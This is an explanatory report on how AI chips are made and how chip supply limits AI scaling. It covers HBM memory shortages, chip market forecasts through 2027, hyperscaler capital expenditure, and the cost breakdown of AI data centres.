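# Semiconductor Investment and Chip Supply as Limits on AI Scaling

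## What is an AI chip made of, and why does AI progress depend on its supply?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the work in a modern AI model consists of simple multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs huge numbers of them in parallel. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI developers have improved their systems partly through AI scaling, which means using more computing power, or compute, for research, training and running the finished models.

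A few companies supply that compute. By the end of 2025, five designers had together delivered about 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and more than 66% of the computing capacity. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and most of its rivals also rely on other firms to make their chips.

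### From design to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei first decide what a chip must do, then design its circuits and use specialised software to turn them into a physical blueprint. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, this takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. Google has long developed its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, draws on the design firms Marvell and Alchip. Each blueprint fits a particular manufacturing process, so a designer who cannot get enough capacity from one chipmaker cannot simply send the same files to another.

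The blueprint goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this cycle to build the chip in layers, which takes hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips use leading-edge logic, meaning processors made with the newest manufacturing processes, currently called 5, 3 and 2 nanometre. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) controls about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. Most large chip designers rely on TSMC. Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC and it depends on a separate manufacturing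 chain.

A wafer holds dozens of AI chip dies, the bare rectangles of finished silicon, and many of them don't work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data reports that typically 50–85% of dies work at advanced processes, and that this share falls as dies get larger.

A fast processor spends much of its time idle if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this idle time by delivering data faster. Manufacturers stack chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and run vertical connections through the stack. The stack sits right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Each generation of AI chip has tended to need more of it. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, carries 80 gigabytes, while the later B300 carries 288. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip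 Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025.

TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins logic and memory. Its method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries dense, short wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Packaging cannot begin until the HBM arrives, and a failed package wastes working logic dies and memory. In Epoch AI's model, logic wafers leave the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. A missed memory delivery therefore affects chip sales about two months later.

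The packaged chip must then be built into a computer. Nvidia's February 2026 annual report lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. Dozens of companies make servers, so this end of the supply chain is much less concentrated. One rack of Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. The buyer installs the racks in a data centre and connects them to networking equipment, cooling and power.

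### How to count compute

"Compute" can mean a rate, in operations per second, or a total, such as all the operations that went into training a model. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. For ordinary, "dense" calculations, the speed is half that, about 1,979 trillion. At the dense rate, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, though real training runs fall short of peak speed.

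Because chips differ so much in speed, a count of chips is a poor measure of compute. Analysts often convert to H100-equivalents (H100e) instead:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit speed of an H100)

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's Rubin performs 17.5 quadrillion operations per second, or about 8.8 H100e.

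The unit is based on specified peak speed, but a chip's practical performance also depends on factors such as memory. Rubin has 8.8 times the speed of an H100 but only 3.6 times the memory, so the unit can overstate its practical performance. The unit can also understate growth in useful capacity. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

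Companies more often announce their plans in gigawatts. A gigawatt of AI capacity means the chips and equipment in a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole site draws about twice as much as its chips alone, so a gigawatt supports around 700,000 H100s. Nvidia's planning figure for Rubin is 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Those provide about 3.5 million H100e, five times as much compute from the same electricity. Estimating compute from gigawatts therefore requires knowing the type of chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or 0.9 million per gigawatt.

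Much confusion about chip supply comes from mixing up the stock, which is all the compute in existence on a given date, with the flow, which is the compute chipmakers add in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI puts the stock of AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. (The number of chips was also about 20 million, because older, weaker chips and newer, stronger ones averaged out near one H100.) Some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100e were running at that date if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. As an example of flow, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter across the industry has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

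The stock of AI computing power keeps growing even when annual chip production stays flat. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies additions of about 13 million H100 equivalents. If chipmakers had then added the same amount every year, with no retirements, the stock would still have grown by about two-thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027. A ceiling on chip production would therefore slow the growth of compute over several years rather than stop it at once.

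### Why developers want more of it

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) calls this growth a major driver of better AI. Part of it came from faster chips, and part from using more of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of a newer type. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus, then the leading AI supercomputer, had 200,000. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year, so the systems' total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. Developers made up much of the difference between that and the growth in training compute by training for longer, but training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely.

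Researchers also use chips for experiments, testing changes to the model, the data and the training method on smaller training runs before committing to a large one. A developer with fewer chips tests fewer ideas or waits longer for each result. Some of these experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Progress therefore comes from better algorithms as well as more chips, and the two are hard to separate because finding better algorithms takes chips.

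Running a finished model, or inference, takes compute for every answer. Demand grows with the number of users and the work behind each request. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have increased the work per request. "One prompt can launch a thousand-step journey," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when Nvidia (2026) announced that Rubin was entering full production. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, but revenue growth at Anthropic, one of its customers, is consistent with it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, amid surging demand for coding and agent products.

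All three uses draw on the same pool of chips, so a developer that uses more of them to serve paying customers has fewer left for research, at least until the revenue buys more. Compute is also these companies' largest expense, at 54–62% of total spending where Epoch AI could find a breakdown.

### What it means for one input to be the limit

Suppose that in one month suppliers can deliver enough logic for 100 chips, memory for 60 and packaging for 80. Every chip needs all three, so output equals the smallest of these numbers, which is 60. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output, and more logic or packaging would not help. The table shows how the example changes as suppliers expand.

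| Situation | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Chips made | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 | Memory |
| Memory expands to 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | Packaging |
| Packaging expands to 120 | 100 | 90 | 120 | 90 | Memory |
| Memory expands to 120 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 100 | Logic |

In the second row, memory makers raised their capacity by half, but chip output rose by only a third because packaging became the next limit. Each supplier's investment pays off only as far as the others keep up, so a supplier deciding whether to build has to guess what the others will do. In 2025, similarly, TSMC expanded packaging and memory became the tighter limit. Electricity can also limit the use of finished chips, which may sit in a warehouse until there is enough power to run them.

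The example simplifies by treating the amount of each input in a chip as fixed, though designers can change it between products. The memory in 60 B300s would be enough for about 120 of Nvidia's older H200s, which carry 141 gigabytes each. H200s are weaker chips, but a designer short of memory has some room to trade one input against another.

The effects of a shortage depend on who else uses the scarce input. Leading-edge logic also goes into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, and the four largest US designers of AI chips took only about 11% of it in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. They could get more by outbidding other customers, including phone makers, so a shortage of logic would show up first as higher prices. They couldn't do the same for HBM in the second half of 2025, because they were already taking nearly all of it. When AI companies bid mainly against each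 other, higher prices affect which of them gets the memory but don't increase the supply until new capacity opens. Buyers therefore wait longer and get fewer chips than they would have bought.

Buyers try to secure supply in advance. Nvidia says that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits. Such deals can give suppliers the confidence to expand, but they also tie up capacity that smaller customers might have used. The companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of those industries in 2025.

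## How large is the chip market, and how much of its growth is higher prices?

Chipmakers sold about $796 billion of semiconductors in 2025. In December 2026 the industry's statistics body forecast sales of $1.80 trillion for 2026. Most of the increase comes from memory chips, which are selling at far higher prices in only slightly larger volumes. Their prices were already rising in 2025 and rose much faster in 2026.

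### How the industry counts its sales

The standard figures for the chip market come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies founded in 1986. According to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, member companies regularly report their revenue, and WSTS adds estimates for companies that don't take part. Outside agents pool the confidential data. WSTS forecasts are the shared opinion of its members. Each member gives its view of the next four years, WSTS combines the answers statistically, and the members' market experts agree on a consensus at a meeting each spring and autumn.

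WSTS more than doubled its forecast for 2026 semiconductor sales in under two years. In spring 2025 it expected $761 billion, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor sales increase 4.7% month-to-month in October*. It raised the forecast to $975 billion in December 2025, in *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), and to $1.51 trillion in June 2026, in *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). In December 2026 it forecast $1.80 trillion for 2026 and $2.60 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

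The table compares the last three forecasts for 2026 with actual sales in 2025, in billions of dollars. Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Product | 2025 sales | 2026, forecast in Dec 2025 | 2026, forecast in June 2026 | 2026, forecast in Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230 | 295 | 804 | 1,023 |
| Logic | 300 | 391 | 411 | 465 |
| Everything else | 266 | 290 | 296 | 315 |
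| Total | 796 | 975 | 1,511 | 1,803 |

In the latest WSTS forecast, memory sales grow by 345% in 2026 and account for $793 billion of the $1,008 billion increase in chip sales, or 79%. Logic, the category that includes Nvidia's GPUs, grows by 55% and contributes 16%. All other categories, from microprocessors to sensors, make up the remaining 5%. Over twelve months, WSTS raised its 2026 forecast by $828 billion, and memory accounted for 88% of that.

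The research firm Gartner also raised its own forecast of chip revenue for the year, from $1.32 trillion in April (Gartner, 2026) to $1.56 trillion by August (Gartner, 2026). Memory accounted for 87% of the increase. Gartner expected the market excluding memory to grow by 22%.

The August forecast also put AI data centres at 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, about $570 billion, and more than 53% by 2030. In April, Gartner had put "AI semiconductors" at about 30% of revenue, but the two categories may cover different products, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. Both figures are also shares of revenue, so higher server memory prices can raise them even if AI chip production doesn't increase.

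### How much of the growth in memory is price

Memory revenue is the average price per bit multiplied by the number of bits sold. Gartner's April forecast gives both revenue and prices, so growth from higher prices can be separated from growth in bits sold. Gartner expected average prices in 2026 to be 125% higher than in 2025 for DRAM and 234% higher for NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off and is used in phones and solid-state drives. It expected total memory revenue to rise from $216 billion to $633 billion, or 2.93-fold.

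The two price rises have to be combined according to the size of each product. Gartner's figures imply that DRAM brought in about 73% of memory revenue in 2025, so:

Average price increase = 0.73 × 2.25 + 0.27 × 3.34 ≈ 2.54-fold

Volume increase = 2.93 ÷ 2.54 ≈ 1.15-fold

Memory makers would therefore sell about 15% more memory. At 2025 prices, that would add about $32 billion to their revenue. Higher prices account for the other $385 billion, more than 90% of the increase. The split is rough because a shift towards HBM, which costs more per bit, can be counted as either higher prices or higher volume.

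Actual sales early in the year followed the same pattern. Memory revenue in April 2026 was 359% higher than a year earlier, according to the Japanese chip analyst Satoru Oyama (2026) in *存储市场今年将暴涨249.5%，但明年呢？* ("The memory market will soar 249.5% this year, but what about next year?"). But the number of bits shipped had not increased much for either DRAM or NAND.

Prices for the memory in servers rose even faster than the market average. The research firm TrendForce tracks contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025 and was on course to rise by about another 270% in 2026. Together, those increases would take it to six times its mid-2025 price. (TrendForce measures from the start of a period to its end, while Gartner compares one year's average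 with the next, which gives a smaller number when prices climb throughout the year.)

DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service, published an estimate that DRAM supply in 2026 was only 1–2% short of demand. Even a small shortage can raise prices sharply, because an AI server cannot run without memory and a cloud company would rather pay several times the old price than leave the rest of the machine unused. Makers of phones and computers then have to match that price, put less memory in each device or sell fewer devices. Gartner expects high memory prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028.

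Memory makers could not quickly produce more. They had planned for modest growth. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that DRAM investment would rise 14%, with little effect on the number of bits produced. HBM production was also taking up factory space that would otherwise have been used for ordinary DRAM.

WSTS's public forecasts give only dollars, so the same calculation is not possible for its $1.80 trillion figure, but a rough estimate can be made. If memory makers sold 25% more bits in 2026, a generous assumption, memory revenue at 2025 prices would be $288 billion instead of the forecast $1,023 billion. The whole chip market would then grow by 34% instead of 127%, and part of that 34% would still come from higher prices for logic chips.

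### Why chip sales are a poor measure of compute

Higher memory prices can raise revenue without adding any compute. TrendForce puts the 2027 price of HBM4, the type of memory in Nvidia's Rubin, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, so the memory for one chip would cost between about $6,900 and $12,700. For a million Rubins, memory makers would receive between $6.9 billion and $12.7 billion, and buyers would get 8.8 million H100e at either price.

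Much of the memory revenue has even less to do with AI chips. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules together take 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026. The rest goes into phones, personal computers, cars and other products. When a phone maker pays twice as much for the same memory, chip market revenue grows without any increase in the supply of AI chips.

Growth in chip sales can also understate growth in compute. In 2025 sales rose by 26%, while the compute in AI chips sold each quarter was growing an estimated 2.5-fold a year. Compute grew faster because newer chips provided more of it per dollar and AI chips made up a growing share of the market. In 2026 sales are set to grow about 2.3-fold, close to the growth in compute, but this is a coincidence because most of the extra revenue comes from higher memory prices.

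Revenue is also a poor guide to how much factory capacity AI chips use, because a dollar of AI chip sales takes up much less factory output than a dollar of phone chip sales. Oyama puts Nvidia's share of the logic market at over 70%, yet the four largest US designers of AI chips used only an estimated 11% of leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025. The figures cover different periods and groups of companies, but those differences can't explain such a wide gap.

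Higher memory prices can reduce the number of AI chips that a given budget buys. TrendForce estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The second figure looks very high, since it would leave less than a third for processors, networking, buildings and power. TrendForce concludes that if chip designers pass on the cost of memory, cloud companies will have to spend more to get the same number of AI chips, or accept less memory in each system. That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share. Some cloud companies have limited their exposure by signing long-term contracts with price ceilings.

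### How far the forecasts can be trusted

TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) also missed the surge, forecasting 26% growth, to $1.05 trillion. In late April, IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) put the 2026 market at $1.29 trillion. Estimates of past sales differ too, with IDC's figure for 2025, $843 billion, 6% above WSTS's.

The forecasters seem to have assumed that growth would hold steady or slow down. Memory sales in September 2025 were 51% higher than a year earlier, but in December 2025 WSTS forecast growth of only 39% for 2026. Total chip sales grew by 87% in the first four months of 2026, and in June WSTS forecast 90% for the full year. Year-on-year growth sped up after both forecasts. The December 2026 forecast should be much closer to the actual total, because three quarters of the year's results were already in. Sales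 had reached $702 billion by the end of June and passed $1 trillion by August, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026).

WSTS's forecasts were also too low before memory prices rose sharply. In spring 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast sales of $687 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was 16% higher. Most of the error was in logic chips, which brought in $300 billion when WSTS had expected a little over $200 billion. So the industry first underestimated demand for AI processors and then the effect of that demand on memory prices. The next forecast could instead be too high. A method that projects recent growth forward will overestimate sales once prices fall, and more than half of the $2.60 trillion forecast for 2027 is memory.

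### When memory prices may ease

WSTS expects memory revenue to grow by about another 50% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. TrendForce expects prices of general-purpose DRAM to level off. At a presentation on 18 November 2026, it forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. These compound to an increase of 8–31% over the year.

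The two forecasts are compatible, because prices ended 2026 far above their average for the year. Suppose the price of a unit of memory is $1 at the end of one year and rises over the next four quarters to $1.75, $2.50, $3.25 and $4. The average for that year is about $2.88. If the price then stays at $4, the following year's average is still 39% higher. Memory makers also expect to ship more bits in 2027, and TrendForce thinks HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140%.

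Expectations of when prices will fall have changed almost as quickly as the revenue forecasts. In April Gartner expected no meaningful relief until late 2027. In September the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell was more optimistic, expecting the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly during 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). In October unnamed industry sources were much more pessimistic, expecting supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast of growing output.

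TrendForce now expects NAND prices to fall first. In July it expected the shortage to ease in the second half of 2027, according to its *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026). By 25 November it expected prices to slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall across all NAND products from the second. Kwon (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* ("Samsung and SK face falling NAND prices next year, and smaller rises for DRAM"), attributes this to Chinese cloud companies cutting their orders for 2027. They had begun to do so partly because they had built up stocks and partly because they could not get enough GPUs.

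North American cloud companies quickly took the DRAM that the Chinese buyers gave up, so TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce in 2027, with prices flat in the second half. It cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, still well above the $903 billion that TrendForce (2026) had predicted in May. Two days later it forecast that contract prices for all types of DRAM would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, as the Japanese site すまほん!! reported in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) ("Will the memory price surge end after late 2027?"). TrendForce expects slower growth in server shipments to let the expanding supply catch up.

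Oyama expects a downturn sooner, in 2027 for DRAM and 2028 for NAND. He suspects that worried customers have ordered more memory than they need and will cancel the extra orders at the first sign of better supply. He admits that this is a minority view, and the strong second half of 2026 counts somewhat against it. But orders placed out of fear look the same as real demand until buyers cancel them. If memory prices fall, the chip market could shrink in dollars even while factories make more AI chips than ever.

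## How is AI investment divided between chips and everything around them?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computing equipment, and the rest on the building, power and cooling. Designers such as Nvidia charge several times what the parts of an AI chip cost, so the companies that make those parts receive much less than buyers pay for the chip.

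### How much the hyperscalers spend

Analysts call the largest data-centre owners hyperscalers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their combined capex at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Part of the 2026 figure is still an estimate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what the four largest spenders told investors in January and in October, in billions of dollars:

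| Company | 2026 capex, January guidance | 2026 capex, October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weaker demand.

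The October guidance for 2027 gave no total, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Vanguard's consensus is about $1.1 trillion for 2027, followed by almost no growth through 2030. Past forecasts were too low, which is a reason to doubt that plateau. In December 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), analysts expected the four companies and Oracle to spend a little over $600 billion in 2026. The four will now spend at least $720 billion without Oracle.

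Capex also leaves out many data-centre leases, even though they commit companies to paying rent for many years. Morgan Stanley added leases to its forecast and included neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips. Its totals are about $980 billion for 2026, $1.58 trillion for 2027 and $1.81 trillion for 2028, according to Zhang, in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元* ("AI capex hides a 'lease bill': Morgan Stanley raises its 2027 investment figure to $1.5 trillion"). Leases make up $195 billion of the 2027 total.

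Some capex has little to do with AI. IEEE ComSoc attributed about 75% of the 2026 capex forecast to AI infrastructure. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex in the third quarter.

Some of the money also pays for equipment that will arrive years later. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a big part of Google's budget was going to deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and another part to data centres for 2027. Dividing $730 billion by a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt gives about 15 gigawatts, but because of this early spending, that is not a reliable estimate of the capacity the four companies will add in 2026.

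### What one gigawatt costs

In October 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs about $35 billion. The table combines the parts of Bernstein's cost breakdown reported in a blog post by Techflie (2025) and in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The dollar amounts are calculated from the percentages, and the last row is the remainder.

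| Item | Share of cost | Billions of dollars per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking: switches, network processors and cards, copper cables | 9–12% | 3.2–4.2 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Power and cooling systems | about 33% | about 11.6 |
| Everything else, including other server parts, buildings and land | 15–18% | 5–6 |

Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total cost, transformers for 5%, and the batteries and electronics that bridge power cuts for 4%. Cooling accounts for another 4%, and Bernstein expects more of that spending to go to liquid cooling as racks draw more power.

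Other estimates range from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, partly because analysts measure the gigawatt at different points. They may count the power used by the servers, by all the IT equipment (which adds the switches between servers), or by the whole site (which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses). A site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The same data centre cost closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site.

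The data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, shows the same effect. Epoch AI earlier estimated its cost at $34.5 billion for 910 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.1 gigawatts for the whole site. By October 2026 the site had grown, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* put the cost at $39.3 billion for 1,037 megawatts. Both estimates equal about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or a little over $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site. Epoch AI makes these estimates by working out a site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then applying a cost model.

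The split also depends on the type of chip. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, so Amazon does not pay Nvidia's margin on them. Patel's figure of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt came from a discussion of Nvidia's Rubin. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, put the cost for the same generation at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That covers up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, so the racks alone would cost $32 billion, or 69% of the total.

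Those racks would hold about 256,000 Rubins, but Nvidia's planning figure is 400,000 per gigawatt. At that density, the racks alone would cost $51 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on how much electricity the analyst allows for each chip.

A data centre can cost more per gigawatt but less per unit of compute. New Carlisle provides 818,000 H100e at about $48,000 each. Foxconn's Rubin data centre would cost more per gigawatt but provide about 2.3 million H100e, at roughly $21,000 each.

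### What the companies themselves report

Alphabet gives the clearest split, with about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Microsoft divides its capex by how long the assets last. About three-quarters of the $45.2 billion it spent in the same quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* ("Microsoft's latest results are out") (Lu, 2026). Microsoft said this included higher costs for memory and storage.

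These shares are close to the 68% for IT hardware in Epoch AI's typical data centre and the 69% for racks in Foxconn's, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Alphabet sorts its spending by type of asset and Microsoft by lifespan, and both also buy servers for work unrelated to AI.

Leasing makes computing equipment look like a larger share of AI investment than it is. A company that rents a building and fills it with its own servers reports the servers as capex, while the cost of the building may appear elsewhere. Two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas should cost $41 billion in total, but Meta owns 20% of them and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Morgan Stanley expects Oracle to add $57 billion of leases in 2027, Microsoft $45 billion and Meta $37 billion.

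Morgan Stanley also estimated that about 65% of the $1.58 trillion for 2027 would go to S&P 500 companies and that Nvidia would receive about two-thirds of that, which implies about 43% of the total. Networking suppliers would receive about 25% of hyperscaler capex, at least twice the share Bernstein estimated. The networking share overlaps with Nvidia's because Nvidia sells networking equipment as well as GPUs.

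The bank expects Nvidia's share to stay large. It thinks Feynman, a later Nvidia platform, could bring the company more than $50 billion in revenue per gigawatt. That is more than Foxconn's estimate for an entire Rubin data centre.

### What is inside the price of a chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $22 billion on AI chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. The estimates cover only the chip itself, not racks or networking.

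| Component | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts, such as the substrate and power delivery | 15% | 10% |

Component prices are mostly confidential, so the shares are uncertain. Setting every price at the edge of its plausible range puts memory's share between 42% and 62% in early 2024 and between 54% and 73% in late 2025. These ranges overlap slightly, but memory's share very likely rose, because designers were putting much more memory into each chip over the same period.

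The $52 billion that designers spent on components in 2025 equals only about an eighth of hyperscaler capex that year. The true proportion is smaller still, because other customers bought some of the chips. Much of the difference between the cost of the components and the price of the chip is the designer's gross margin:

Gross margin = (selling price − cost of making the product) ÷ selling price

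Techflie puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 70%. In Bernstein's breakdown, the buyer pays $13.7 billion for the GPUs in a one-gigawatt data centre. About $4.1 billion of that covers the cost of making them, and $9.6 billion is Nvidia's gross profit. That gross profit is 27% of the cost of the whole data centre, not far below the share for all its power and cooling systems. Chip factories and memory makers each receive about $1–1.2 billion.

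Making a GPU costs more than its components, since Nvidia also pays for work such as assembly and testing. Nvidia also has to pay for research, chip design and software out of its gross profit. Amazon and Google avoid much of Nvidia's margin when they use their own chips, but they have to cover design costs themselves and pay partners such as Broadcom.

If chip designers maintain their percentage margins, a rise in component prices can cost the final buyer much more than it costs the designers. HBM for the four designers cost roughly $30 billion in 2025. If its price had doubled and the designers had passed on only the extra cost, buyers would have paid another $30 billion, equal to 7% of hyperscaler capex. If the designers had all kept a 70% gross margin, the increase would have been $100 billion, or 24%. Designers can also set prices between these two levels, and TrendForce expects higher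 memory costs to give Nvidia and others a justification for raising prices.

### Does memory take 30% of capex?

In the same interview, Patel confirmed an estimate from his firm, SemiAnalysis, that memory would account for about 30% of large technology companies' capex in 2026. That would be about $180 billion of the $600 billion of capex that Patel was discussing. SemiAnalysis had put the share at about 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Today.

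The estimate covers the ordinary DRAM and flash memory in servers as well as HBM. It depends on how analysts count the memory inside a GPU. Nvidia buys that memory and resells it as part of the chip, so the hyperscaler pays Nvidia's margin on top of the memory maker's price. Patel noted that an exact calculation would have to separate the margin from the memory price.

The memory market is large enough for the figure to be possible. In August, Gartner forecast memory sales of $837 billion in 2026. Thirty per cent of the four companies' latest guidance is about $220 billion, or roughly a quarter of those sales.

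Later estimates of memory's share are much higher. TrendForce puts it at 47% for 2026, including HBM. Morgan Stanley puts it at 48% without HBM, according to *摩根士丹利预计明年全球云端资本支出1.2万亿美元，存储超一半* ("Morgan Stanley expects global cloud capex of $1.2 trillion next year, with more than half going on memory"; Wang, 2026). The bank applied that share to worldwide cloud capex of more than $900 billion, which gives at least $430 billion of memory spending. Cloud companies would then be buying about half of the world's memory by value, even before counting HBM. That is possible, since AI chips and servers take about half of all DRAM, but the estimate looks high.

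The companies' own figures suggest a lower share for memory. If memory took 47% of Alphabet's spending, only 18% would be left for all its processors, networking and other server parts. TrendForce's forecast for 2027, 68%, is more than the share Alphabet spends on servers and networking combined. Morgan Stanley's estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. If Nvidia received 43% of the money and makers of non-HBM memory received 53%, the bank's figure for 2027, only 4% would be left for buildings, power and cooling. Double counting may explain part of this, because Nvidia buys non-HBM memory and resells it in its systems.

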